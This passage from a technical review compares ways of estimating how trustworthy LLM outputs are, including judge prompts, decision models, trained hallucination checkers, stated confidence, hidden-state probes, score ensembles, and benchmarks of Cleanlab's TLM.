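Five levels also leave few possible thresholds. Goh and colleagues got worse results with scales of 1 to 10 and 1 to 100, but their models date from 2024. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared scales on ten newer models and found a small advantage for finer ones. After conversion to a seven-point scale, the average error was 0.44 points for the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales and 0.55 for the two coarser scales. Those judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, though, so a team grading answers should try both kinds of scale on its own graded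 set.

With a simpler prompt, the grader labels an answer correct, incorrect or uncertain, as in BSDetector's self-reflection questions. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses a similar prompt, in which the judge decides whether an output meets a written criterion, fails it or is impossible to assess. These verdicts are easy to act on, since a system can release the outputs judged correct, block those judged incorrect and send the rest to a person.

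Two error rates describe a judge that answers only "correct" or "incorrect". Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes q₁ for the share of right answers that the judge accepts and q₀ for the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a share θ of all answers is right, then

Share judged correct = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

Suppose 80% of answers are right, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and rejects 70% of the wrong ones. It will accept 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, of all answers. This is close to the true 80%, so the judge looks accurate when only the overall rate is reported, even though it accepts 30% of the wrong answers.

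Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as J = q₁ + q₀ − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. If the judge gives only a two-way verdict, its AUROC is (1 + J)/2. When Mistral Large judged answers to mathematics questions, J was 0.40 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.52 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. For biology, J was 0.09 and 0.38, or AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.69. The same judge can be useful for one model and subject and barely better than guessing for another.

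### Judges that return probabilities

A team can get a finer score from a judge by using the probability of its verdict. Many providers of large models don't expose token probabilities, but a new kind of product, the decision model, is designed to return probabilities. It takes a question, some material and a list of permitted answers, and gives a probability for each answer without writing any text. According to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), the company TypeSafe opened early access to Jev, the first decision model, on 15 September 2026. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and TypeSafe reports response times of 70 to 500 milliseconds. TypeSafe has not made Jev's training data or architecture public. Perplexity's Decider, a fine-tuned version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, costs less than half as much as Jev.

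Liu and colleagues compared five decision models with gpt-6-sol on 9,852 items. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of bad outputs a judge flags and the percentage of good outputs it passes.

| Type of error | gpt-6-sol | Best decision model |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 81.6 | 78.9 |
| Makes up facts | 82.1 | 82.7 |
| Conflicts with the supplied documents | 82.7 | 82.7 |
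| Contradicts itself | 77.1 | 73.3 |
| Ignores instructions | 78.9 | 71.1 |

Decision models did as well as gpt-6-sol at checking answers against documents. Checking all 2,675 answers cost 9 cents with the Decider and $10.97 with gpt-6-sol. Decision models did worse on tasks that required following an argument or checking a list of instructions.

Graders with equal accuracy can make very different kinds of mistakes. On the document task, the Decider missed 31.5% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the good ones, while gpt-6-sol missed 5.9% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged 28.8% of the good ones. A company worried about missing bad answers would prefer gpt-6-sol at these settings, but it could also make the Decider stricter by moving its threshold.

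Probabilities from judges are often too high. When Liu and colleagues asked gpt-6-sol to state a probability with its verdict, it gave at least 0.9 in 88% of cases, and those cases included 69% of its mistakes. Most of the decision models were only mildly overconfident, but their confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones only moderately well, with AUROCs of about 0.7.

### Choosing a judge

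The model that wrote the answer is the easiest judge to set up. The company needs no second contract and sends its documents to only one provider. The usual objection is that a model is biased towards its own work. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) puts this self-preference at 10 to 25% and recommends a judge from a different model family.

It is hard to measure how strongly judges favour their own answers, because a judge may prefer its own wrong answer only when the question is too hard for it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than an equally bad one from a comparable model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) tested judges on medical cases containing deliberate errors, and found that apparent favouritism towards a judge's own family disappeared after accounting for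 the type of error. A judge from another provider is still the safer choice, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that judges from different vendors often make the same mistakes.

Other known biases matter less for trust scores than for rankings of models. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists position bias, a preference for an answer because of its place in the order, as one of the most studied. Position bias can't arise when a judge sees only one answer, but the judge can still favor long answers or a confident tone. Favoring a confident tone is a particular problem because language models also write their wrong answers confidently.

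Larger or newer models do not always make better judges. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges mainly by having them pick the better of two answers. On LLMBar, a deliberately tricky test, accuracy rose from 46.3% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 67.8% with the largest, and the best judge they tried, GLM-5.1, reached 90.0%. On another test, PandaLM, the largest Qwen3 model did no better (76.9%) than the smallest (77.9%). Across four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model, no release was significantly better than the one before it on any dataset.

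A much better model usually makes a better judge. A routine upgrade may not make the judge better, but it can change how strict the judge is, so a team that replaces its judge should set its threshold again. Vaugrante and Hagendorff measured leniency as the share of a judge's mistakes in which it accepted a wrong answer. Switching models moved this share by up to 56.1 percentage points, and more detailed instructions lowered it by 28.9 points. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because these judges could see the reference answer, which a live judge can't.

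Some outputs are too hard for even strong judges to grade reliably. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) planted errors in the work of AI research agents, which search for sources and write reports. The best judge, GPT-5.3-codex, detected 54.5% of the tool-use errors and 47.5% of the errors in the final reports. Claims unsupported by the evidence were among the hardest errors to catch, which weakens the case for checking long outputs against many documents.

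### Trained checkers

Sardana describes three trained checkers that developers often use with RAG systems.

| Checker | Input | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM 2.1 (Vectara) | Retrieved text and answer | Probability from 0 to 1 | Hallucinated and correct responses from various LLMs |
| Lynx (Patronus AI) | Question, document and answer | Reasoning, then "pass" or "fail" | Llama 3 models fine-tuned on RAG answers with correctness labels |
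| Prometheus 2 | Instruction, answer and a five-level rubric | Written feedback, then a score from 1 to 5 | Mistral models fine-tuned on ratings of LLM responses |

HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, measures whether the answer is consistent with the text, not whether it is true. If the text is "I am in the United States" and the answer is "I am in California", HHEM gives a score of 0.3, because California is possible but the text does not support it. Sardana got better results by adding the user's question to the text. HHEM is fast because it doesn't have to write anything. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports that HHEM finished a test in 10 minutes, while KnowHalu, which puts each answer through several LLM steps, took about 8 hours.

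Lynx and Prometheus 2 are trained checkers, but they are closer to ordinary judges. Both write out their reasoning, and the versions Sardana tested are large and need suitable hardware. Lynx has 70 billion parameters, and Prometheus 2 is a mixture of eight 7-billion-parameter experts. Prometheus 2 also needs a rubric for each application. For medical research, Sardana's rubric reserved the top score for answers that reflect the evidence perfectly and acknowledge its limits.

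*HalluGuard* (2025) mentions two smaller alternatives. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 has 8 billion parameters and gives a yes-or-no verdict with optional reasoning. MiniCheck was trained on synthetic data and matched GPT-4 on benchmarks that involve checking several facts together.

Checkers may work less well on newer LLMs because, as Sardana points out, they learned from the errors of particular LLMs, and newer ones may make different errors. A checker trained on answers that invent names and dates may not notice a subtle misreading of a table. An ordinary judge doesn't depend on old examples, at least not directly. Differences between tasks can cause the same problem, since developers use the word "hallucination" for different things. *Mycelium* (2026), a review of such detectors, notes that they are often trained and tested on substantially different prediction problems.

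A medical system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar illustrates the risk. According to *MAM-AI* (2026), Lynx caught nearly every hallucination in the system's answers, but only 36 to 57% of the answers it flagged contained one. It also flagged refusals and incomplete answers. The developers had gpt-5 reread every flagged answer to filter out false alarms, a sensible way to use a sensitive but imprecise checker.

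Vectara has partly replaced HHEM. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) cites the limits of existing detectors and introduces FaithJudge, an LLM judge that is given examples of hallucinations marked by people. Vectara now uses FaithJudge for its public ranking of models. HHEM is still attractive for checking live traffic because it is fast.

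### Metrics that check one claim at a time

RAGAS, an open-source toolkit for evaluating RAG systems, breaks the judge's task into parts. For its faithfulness metric, an LLM splits the answer into short statements and checks each one against the retrieved text. The score is the share of statements that the text supports. For a separate relevance metric, an LLM writes questions that the answer would fit, and RAGAS uses embeddings to compare them with the user's question.

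Splitting the answer shows a reviewer which statement failed, but the average score can hide the failure. If the LLM finds five statements in the nitrogen answer and only the one about corn and wheat fails, the answer gets 0.8, and a system that blocks anything below 0.7 would release it. Where one false statement is enough to do harm, flagging any answer with an unsupported statement makes more sense. The method also takes at least two calls and cannot detect errors in the retrieved text.

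### Stated confidence

Stated confidence needs only a few extra tokens and works with any provider, but it is usually too high. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* tested an 8-billion-parameter model trained to predict events. The model was right 70% of the time when it gave a probability of 0.93, and 44% of the time when it gave 0.75.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how one asks for it. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three ways. When they asked for a number, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. They also asked for one of five phrases, ranging from certain to no idea, and the correlation between the phrases and the numbers was only 0.126.

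The third format let the model answer or pass, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and none for passing. Answering gains points on average if the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model that is 90% sure should never pass. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had given a confidence of 90 or more. These are old models with at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

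Rescaling the scores using a set of graded answers can correct the overconfidence, but it doesn't help choose among the answers that all got 95, which may be most of them.

### What happens when most answers get the same score

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, studied this problem on tasks where a model picks a label from a list. They used four datasets:

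| Dataset | Task | Labels | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of sentences from film reviews | 2 | 872 |
| SST-5 | The same, with finer grades | 5 | 2,210 |
| Yahoo! Answers | Topic of a question | 10 | 6,000 |
| Amazon ESCI | Relevance of a product to a search | 4 | 8,604 |

On SST-2, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%. It gave 95% for more than half of its answers. On the other datasets it never used more than 12 values. When asked for a number from 0 to 9 instead, it used seven values on SST-2 and gave most answers an 8 or 9.

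This matters when choosing a threshold. A team that rejected the lowest-scoring 23.6% of the SST-2 answers would reach 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, it would have to reject 39.7%, because there is no threshold in between.

Merdjanovska and colleagues get finer scores from the same reply by using the probabilities of the digits. When a model writes "95", it has also given some probability to other digits in each position. Their method takes the average over all of them:

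Weighted confidence = Σ 10d × P(first digit is d) + Σ d × P(second digit is d)

Both sums run over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is 5 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. The first sum is 88 and the second is 3.5, so the confidence is 91.5 instead of the 95 given by the most likely digits. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they aren't quite, but the first digit matters more. On SST-2, the weighted scores took at least 630 different values, and a team could reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers.

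They compared this method with five others. Two of these need four samples. Consistency sampling uses the share of samples that agree on the most common label, and the other averages the confidence stated in the four samples. The "two guesses" method asks the model for its two most likely labels and a confidence for each. The area under the accuracy-rejection curve appears twice in the table, once with the curve's points joined by straight lines and once with steps. All results are for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets, and costs are relative to asking for the label alone.

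| Method | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | AUROC | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency sampling | 0.808 | 0.683 | 0.573 | 4.0 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 0.661 | 1.7 |
| Two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 0.689 | 2.3 |
| Stated confidence, average of four | 0.741 | 0.734 | 0.678 | 6.8 |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.623 | 1.0 |
| Stated confidence, weighted digits | n/a | 0.736 | 0.670 | 1.7 |

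With steps, weighting the digits did as well as averaging four samples (0.736 versus 0.734) with a quarter of the compute. The improvement over plain stated confidence comes mostly from having more thresholds available, since the AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670.

Consistency sampling fell from first place to last of the original five when the curve changed from straight lines to steps. To see why, suppose a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. On 80 of the answers, all four samples agree, and 60 of those are right. The other 20 have lower agreement, and 10 are right. A team can either keep everything, with an accuracy of 0.70, or reject the 20 and get 0.75. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when the system rejects everything, so a straight line from 0.75 to 1 credits the method with accuracies the team can't get.

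A straight line from 0.75 to 1 implies that accuracy would keep improving if the team rejected more of the 80 answers. But all 80 have the same score, so the team can't use it to choose which ones to reject. The area is 0.845 with straight lines and 0.74 with steps, which keep accuracy at 0.75 until the end. Even if the team rejected tied answers at random, the area would be only about 0.745.

The distortion can rank a useless score above an informative one. If all 100 answers got the same score, the curve would have only its two end points, at 0.70 and 1, and the straight line between them would give an area of 0.85. That is more than the 0.845 for agreement, which contains some information. With steps, the useless score gets 0.70. The choice between straight lines and steps makes almost no difference for scores with many different values, such as the token probabilities in the table. Merdjanovska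 and colleagues found straight lines in the public code of several earlier studies, including *Generating with Confidence*.

On the study's other model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, consistency sampling also dropped from first place to last, this time of four. These results are a reason to be cautious about sampling, but they aren't conclusive. The study used four samples without step-by-step reasoning, which is a weak form of the method, and models often repeat themselves on short labels. Both models are also old by now.

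Weighting the digits was impossible with Claude because Amazon's Bedrock service did not provide its token probabilities. In such cases, asking for two guesses looks like a good substitute, because it had the highest AUROC for both models and needs only one call.

### Probes

A model's hidden states are the long lists of numbers that it computes at each layer while it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier that reads one of these lists, h, and turns it into a score:

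Score = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b on answers with correctness labels, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If a company runs the model itself, it already has the hidden states, so the score takes almost no extra computation. Providers of closed models don't give access to hidden states, but Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) found in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* that an open model can read another model's answer and supply its own hidden states instead. Larger reading models generally worked better, even when they had not written the answer.

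Reported results vary widely. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on four benchmarks, but the probes were trained and tested on different parts of the same benchmarks. Mrykhin and Malykh's simple probes reached 0.704 to 0.755 on trivia, arithmetic and medical questions with Qwen3-32B. Adding a few trainable vectors to the model's input raised the range to 0.783–0.868.

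With Gemma 3 12B, the simple version of the probe scored only 0.512 to 0.568 when trained on two of the three datasets and tested on the third, barely better than guessing. Transfer between similar tasks can work much better. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a probe trained on one set of mathematics problems scored 0.894 on competition problems, compared with 0.752 for token probabilities.

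That paper also suggests that a probe can improve calibration without improving the ranking. On the forecasting model, the probe and the stated probabilities had almost the same AUROC, about 0.76, but the probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probabilities. With a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, the probe was better on both measures.

Several studies find that a probe adds little to simpler signals. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), token probabilities detected errors better than probes did in six of the seven models with more than 410 million parameters. Ghosh and colleagues used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question inconsistently. For factual questions, a classifier that only counted the words in the question usually did about as well as the probe at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. The probe may therefore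 be partly detecting the type of question rather than anything about the model's knowledge. In a test of predicting a different kind of failure, *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) found a statistical tie between a probe and a fitted uncertainty score. It recommends always comparing the two before deciding that access to hidden states is worthwhile.

Unlike judges and sampling, probes can give a score before the model has written anything. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) tested this on 444 programming tasks. A probe applied to the hidden state at the end of the prompt reached an AUROC of 0.881 in predicting whether the code would pass its tests, compared with 0.657 for prompt length. A system could use such a score to send a difficult task to a stronger model or a person without first generating a bad answer.

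## The case for combining both kinds of score

A score that works well for one model or subject can work badly for another. *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* tests more than 15 scores on answers from four models (Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard, 2026). The table gives AUROCs for three of them. Token entropy measures how widely the model's probability spreads over possible next tokens. Entailment measures how far ten sampled answers and the original imply each other. P(True) again comes from asking the model whether its own answer is right. The ensemble in the last column combines all the scores.

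| Model | Questions | Token entropy | Entailment | P(True) | Best ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mathematics (OpenR1-Math) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Facts (SimpleQA) | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o mini | Mathematics (BigMath) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Facts (HotpotQA) | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, P(True) is easily better than entailment and token entropy on mathematics, but entailment is far better on facts. For GPT-4o mini, token entropy is the best of the three on mathematics.

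Bouchard and Chauhan therefore recommend computing several scores and using graded outputs to learn how much weight to give each one. CVS Health, the American pharmacy and health insurance company where they did this work, publishes their toolkit, uqlm, as open-source software. BSDetector, an early method that also combined scores, used fixed weights.

### Learning the weights

The first step is to put every score on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher values for more confidence. The cosine similarity between two embeddings runs from −1 to 1, so the toolkit adds 1 and divides by 2. The ensemble score for an output y is a weighted average of its K scores:

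S(y) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + … + w_K s_K(y)

No weight can be negative, and the weights must sum to 1. An optimisation program tries many sets of weights on the graded outputs and keeps the set with the highest AUROC. It then looks for the threshold with the highest F1, which is 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The program can instead choose the weights and threshold together to maximise F1, which suits a team that will only use one threshold.

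Suppose a team has graded five answers and scored each one by agreement, judge and token probability. The last two columns compare two sets of weights, listed in that order.

| Answer | Agreement | Judge | Token probability | Weights 0.7, 0.3, 0 | Weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| B (right) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| C (right) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
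| D (wrong) | 1.0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| E (wrong) | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

Agreement alone has an AUROC of 0.58, because the model repeats the error in D every time. The judge catches D but accepts E, and its AUROC is 0.67. Token probability scores 0.58. Weighting the three scores 0.7, 0.3 and 0 raises the AUROC to 0.83, but D still ranks above C. Weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 raise it to 1, and any threshold between 0.60 and 0.72 then separates the right answers from the wrong ones.

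With so few answers, many sets of weights would look perfect by luck. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore split the graded answers into five parts, tune the weights on four and test them on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been the test set once, then average the results.

CVS Health's *Tunable Ensemble for LLM Uncertainty (Advanced)*, a tutorial for the toolkit, tunes the weights of four scores on GPT-4o mini's answers to 100 arithmetic questions from SVAMP. Non-contradiction gets a weight of 0.834, the judge 0.123, token probability 0.040 and exact match 0.0025. The judge is GPT-4o mini itself, and it probably gets so little weight because it is bad at this task. The tutorial prints the first five answers, which are all correct, and the judge rejects three.

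As with BSDetector, the judge can't block an error that is repeated in every sample, because full agreement alone adds almost 0.84 to the score, which is above the tuned threshold of 0.74.

On 100 new questions, the tutorial reports an F1 of 0.956, which measures how well the ensemble accepts right answers, not how well it finds wrong ones. GPT-4o mini got 89 of the 100 right, so accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.942. The reported precision and recall imply that the ensemble flagged seven answers, five of them wrong, and missed the other six errors. A team that mainly wants to catch errors would do better to tune for balanced accuracy, which the toolkit also offers.

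### The 2025 study

Bouchard and Chauhan tested the method on six sets of questions. Three of them, GSM8K, SVAMP and CSQA, also appear in the BSDetector tests. Of the others, AI2-ARC is multiple choice, and PopQA and NQ-Open ask for short factual answers. In the published version, the answers came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Bouchard and Chauhan report that the ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 18 of the 24 combinations of model and question set, and a higher F1 in 16.

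Among the single scores, those that use an NLI model to compare samples did well, although the extra samples made them more expensive.

The ensemble could have matched the best single score by giving it all the weight. Where the ensemble lost, its tuned weights must have worked less well on new answers than on the graded answers used to tune them. The comparison also favors the best single score, because a team can't know in advance which score that will be.

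It helps to have a score that doesn't rely on sampling, as results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on CSQA and AI2-ARC show. The model gave almost identical answers each time it was asked the same question, and the sampling scores had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.56, about the same as guessing.

Judges did much worse in the early version of the paper that Bouchard and Chauhan released in April 2025, which covered only GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. On Gemini's SVAMP answers, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.51, against 0.88 for a score based on semantic entropy. Judges this weak could add little to sampling, and the ensemble was also less impressive. By F1 on Gemini's answers, it beat the best single score on one question set, tied on two and lost on three.

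Newer models can do better at judging their own answers. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Chauhan and colleagues found that P(True) was the best single score on both of their mathematics problem sets, with an AUROC of 0.86 on each. The prompt may matter too. Bouchard and Chauhan's early judge had to choose between "correct", "incorrect" and "I am not sure", while their later one saw two worked examples and gave a number from 0 to 100. Neither judge could write out its reasoning first, so the results may understate how well judges perform when they can.

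### Which scores are worth combining

In a 2026 follow-up, Chauhan and colleagues used newer models and added programming tasks and longer texts, which they scored one claim at a time. The best ensemble had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 30 of 32 pairings of model and dataset. However, it was the best of four ways of combining the scores, and a team would have to pick one in advance. Going by the rounded figures, logistic regression alone had a higher AUROC than the best single score in 25 pairings, the same in 5 and a lower one in 2. That is still a strong result, because the best single score was also chosen with hindsight.

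The gains are modest, at 0.01 to 0.02 for programming. They depend on which scores are combined, as the averages over the 20 short-answer combinations show.

| Scores used | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best ensemble of token probabilities from one answer | 0.729 |
| Best ensemble without token probabilities, mostly sampling | 0.787 |
| Best single score of any kind | 0.788 |
| Best ensemble of all scores | 0.819 |

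The six token-probability scores measure nearly the same thing, and combining them beat the best one in only 11 of 20 cases. Ensembles without token probabilities beat the best of their components in 19 of 20. Chauhan and colleagues call these ensembles nearly as effective as the full ensemble, which seems too generous. On average they only match the best single score, and on Gemini 2.5 Flash's OpenR1-Math answers they score 0.785, compared with 0.902 for the full ensemble.

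Combining several judges does not always help. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) tested three panels of LLMs from different families. The panels were more consistent than single models, but none beat the best single model on any measure, apparently because the models tended to make the same mistakes. The benefit of combining scores seems to come more from using different kinds of evidence, such as agreement and self-evaluation, than from using more scores.

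The follow-up did not test the important combination of sampling and a strong outside judge. All its self-evaluations came from the model that wrote the answer, so it doesn't show how much sampling would add to such a judge.

### Labels, calibration and transfer

Logistic regression replaces the weighted average with

S(y) = σ(b + w₁s₁(y) + … + w_K s_K(y))

where σ again maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights can now be negative and don't have to sum to 1. In an early trial, Bouchard and Chauhan found that logistic regression did worse than most of the single scores it combined, and left it out of their results. In the follow-up it was the best all-round choice. The later version penalises large weights and uses cross-validation to decide how strongly, which may explain the improvement, since many of the scores are closely correlated.

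Logistic regression's main advantage over the weighted average is calibration. An average can't be lower than its lowest component, so if all the scores are too high, the average is too. Gemini 2.5 Flash got only 31% of the SimpleQA questions right. Both methods had an AUROC of 0.83 there, but the expected calibration error was 0.42 for the weighted average and 0.08 for logistic regression.

Both methods usually needed only 100 to 200 graded outputs. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, sometimes ranked answers better but needed 300 to 500. These sample sizes can be too small when errors are rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 94% of the HotpotQA questions right, so a graded set of 100 would contain about six errors, too few to judge reliably which scores find them.

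Chauhan and colleagues argue that collecting the labels takes effectively no extra work, because a team needs graded outputs anyway to find out which single score works best. This is a good argument about labelling, but it doesn't apply to the computation needed to run the ensembles. Their short-answer ensembles needed ten extra answers for every output, plus the self-evaluation calls.

Tuning also depends on correct labels. According to Bouchard and colleagues, the toolkit needs an answer key, and the original LLM compares its own answers with that key unless the user supplies a grading program. CVS Health's tutorial instead names HHEM as the default grader. Either grader can make mistakes, and tuning would then reward scores that agree with those mistakes, so checking some grades by hand is worthwhile.

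An ensemble's weights can carry over to similar data. Chauhan and colleagues trained ensembles on one dataset and tested them on another of the same type, such as a different set of mathematics problems. The transferred ensemble beat the best single score in 23 of 28 cases, tied in 2 and lost in 3. Its AUROC was never more than 0.03 below that of an ensemble trained on the new dataset.

They did not test whether a tuned ensemble transfers between subjects or between models, and their other results suggest that it could transfer poorly in both cases. On OpenR1-Math, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.86 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.64 for GPT-4o. An ensemble tuned on Gemini's answers would probably give too much weight to P(True) for GPT-4o, so a team that changes its model should tune again. Calibration may transfer even less well than ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 93% of HotpotQA and 31% of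 SimpleQA, so the same level of agreement could mean very different chances of being right on each dataset.

### Scoring a judge's verdicts

A team without graded outputs can also have a judge decide whether an output is right, then use an uncertainty-based score to estimate how much to trust the verdict.

Chen and Mueller tried this in 2023 with the earlier GPT-4 verdicts on trivia answers. Of those verdicts, 83.67% were right. They applied BSDetector to each verdict as if it were an ordinary answer, then had people replace the lowest-scoring verdicts. Replacing a random 20% would fix a fifth of the wrong verdicts on average and raise accuracy to about 86.9%. Choosing by score corrected more errors than choosing the same number at random, for both the trivia verdicts and GPT-4's ratings of summaries.

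They also tried discarding the 20% of verdicts with the lowest scores, without any human review, and report that accuracy on trivia then consistently reached 1.0. If so, the discarded fifth contained every wrong verdict, a much better separation of right from wrong than BSDetector achieved on the trivia answers themselves. The result would need repeating before anyone relied on it. Discarding verdicts can also distort an estimate of a model's overall accuracy, because the uncertain ones may come from harder questions.

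For live use, a team can combine the verdict and its score into one trust score. If c is the probability that the verdict is right, the output's trust score is c when the verdict is "correct" and 1 − c when it is "incorrect". With c at 0.9, a "correct" verdict gives a trust score of 0.9 and an "incorrect" verdict gives 0.1. An uncertain verdict, with c near 0.5, gives a trust score near 0.5 either way.

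The outputs most likely to be wrong are the ones the judge confidently rejected, so reviewers who check the least certain verdicts are not checking those outputs. Checking uncertain verdicts makes sense for grading a set of outputs accurately, but reviewers who want to find as many errors as possible should start with the lowest trust scores.

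## What head-to-head benchmarks of trust scores and graders found

Most direct tests of uncertainty-based scores against simpler graders come from Cleanlab or its collaborators. In these tests, Cleanlab's TLM ranked first or tied for first on almost every dataset. But Cleanlab was selling TLM at the time, and the judges it was compared with were mostly single calls to small models. Independent tests support comparing repeated answers, but their results are less favorable to BSDetector, the method from which TLM was developed.

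### Question answering in 2024

In early September 2024, Goh and colleagues compared TLM with token probabilities and with self-evaluation, in which a model applies the five-point judge prompt to its own answer. Each of the three models they used scored only its own answers. ARC contains grade-school multiple-choice questions. In Diagnosis, the model chooses one of 22 medical conditions based on a patient's description of the symptoms. The table gives AUROCs for the two OpenAI models.

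| Model | Dataset | Token probability | Self-evaluation | TLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | TriviaQA | 0.640 | 0.574 | 0.817 |
| GPT-4o | ARC | 0.815 | 0.686 | 0.850 |
| GPT-4o | SVAMP | 0.612 | 0.589 | 0.788 |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 0.424 | 0.504 | 0.659 |
| GPT-4o | Diagnosis | 0.730 | 0.596 | 0.722 |
| GPT-4o mini | TriviaQA | 0.715 | 0.678 | 0.809 |
| GPT-4o mini | ARC | 0.754 | 0.719 | 0.867 |
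| GPT-4o mini | SVAMP | 0.863 | 0.838 | 0.933 |
| GPT-4o mini | GSM8K | 0.729 | 0.886 | 0.913 |
| GPT-4o mini | Diagnosis | 0.668 | 0.618 | 0.697 |

For the third model, Claude 3 Haiku, self-evaluation was close to chance, with AUROCs between 0.479 and 0.551, while TLM scored between 0.619 and 0.855. Across the three models, TLM had the highest AUROC in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was GPT-4o's diagnoses, where token probabilities did slightly better.

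TLM's advantage over self-evaluation varies by dataset. Suppose a team has 1,000 answers from GPT-4o, reviews the 200 with the lowest scores and releases the other 800. On TriviaQA, about 42 of the released answers would be wrong with TLM, compared with 88 with self-evaluation. On GSM8K, the figures would be 184 and 204, a much smaller improvement.

For GPT-4o mini on GSM8K, the order reverses at this threshold. Self-evaluation would let through about 126 wrong answers and TLM about 143, even though TLM has the higher AUROC.

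GPT-4o's results on GSM8K look odd. A judge that explains its reasoning should catch at least some mistakes in grade-school arithmetic, and GPT-4o mini did, with an AUROC of 0.886. GPT-4o did no better than guessing as a judge, and its token probabilities did worse. About a quarter of GPT-4o's answers were marked wrong, a high share for that model on such easy problems. It may have answered without writing out the steps, or the marking may have rejected some correct answers, which would make every method look worse.

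TLM's lead was also larger on datasets that its developers had used before. Chen and Mueller had already compared versions of BSDetector on TriviaQA, SVAMP and GSM8K. For the two OpenAI models, TLM beat the better of its two rivals by an average of 0.12 on those three datasets and 0.04 on ARC and Diagnosis. This could mean that the method is overfitted to the first three. But in ARC and Diagnosis the model picks its answer from a list, and token probabilities may simply work better in that format.

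### Answers from retrieved documents

Later that month, *Benchmarking Hallucination Detection Methods in RAG* (Goh, Auner and colleagues, 2024) compared TLM with a wider range of graders. Two came from DeepEval, an open-source testing package. Its version of G-Eval has an LLM work out criteria for factual correctness and apply them to the answer, and its hallucination metric measures how far the answer contradicts the retrieved text. The others were self-evaluation and two RAGAS metrics, faithfulness and answer relevance. All the methods used GPT-4o mini, because RAGAS did worse with its default model.

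TLM came first on all four datasets, but the second-best method varied. On FinanceBench, which asks about company accounts, self-evaluation was the only other method that clearly beat guessing. On CovidQA, where a model can usually find the answer by reading one passage of a scientific paper, RAGAS faithfulness came closest and the remaining methods were far behind. On DROP, which requires counting and comparing facts in a Wikipedia passage, an improved version of RAGAS came next, along with self-evaluation.

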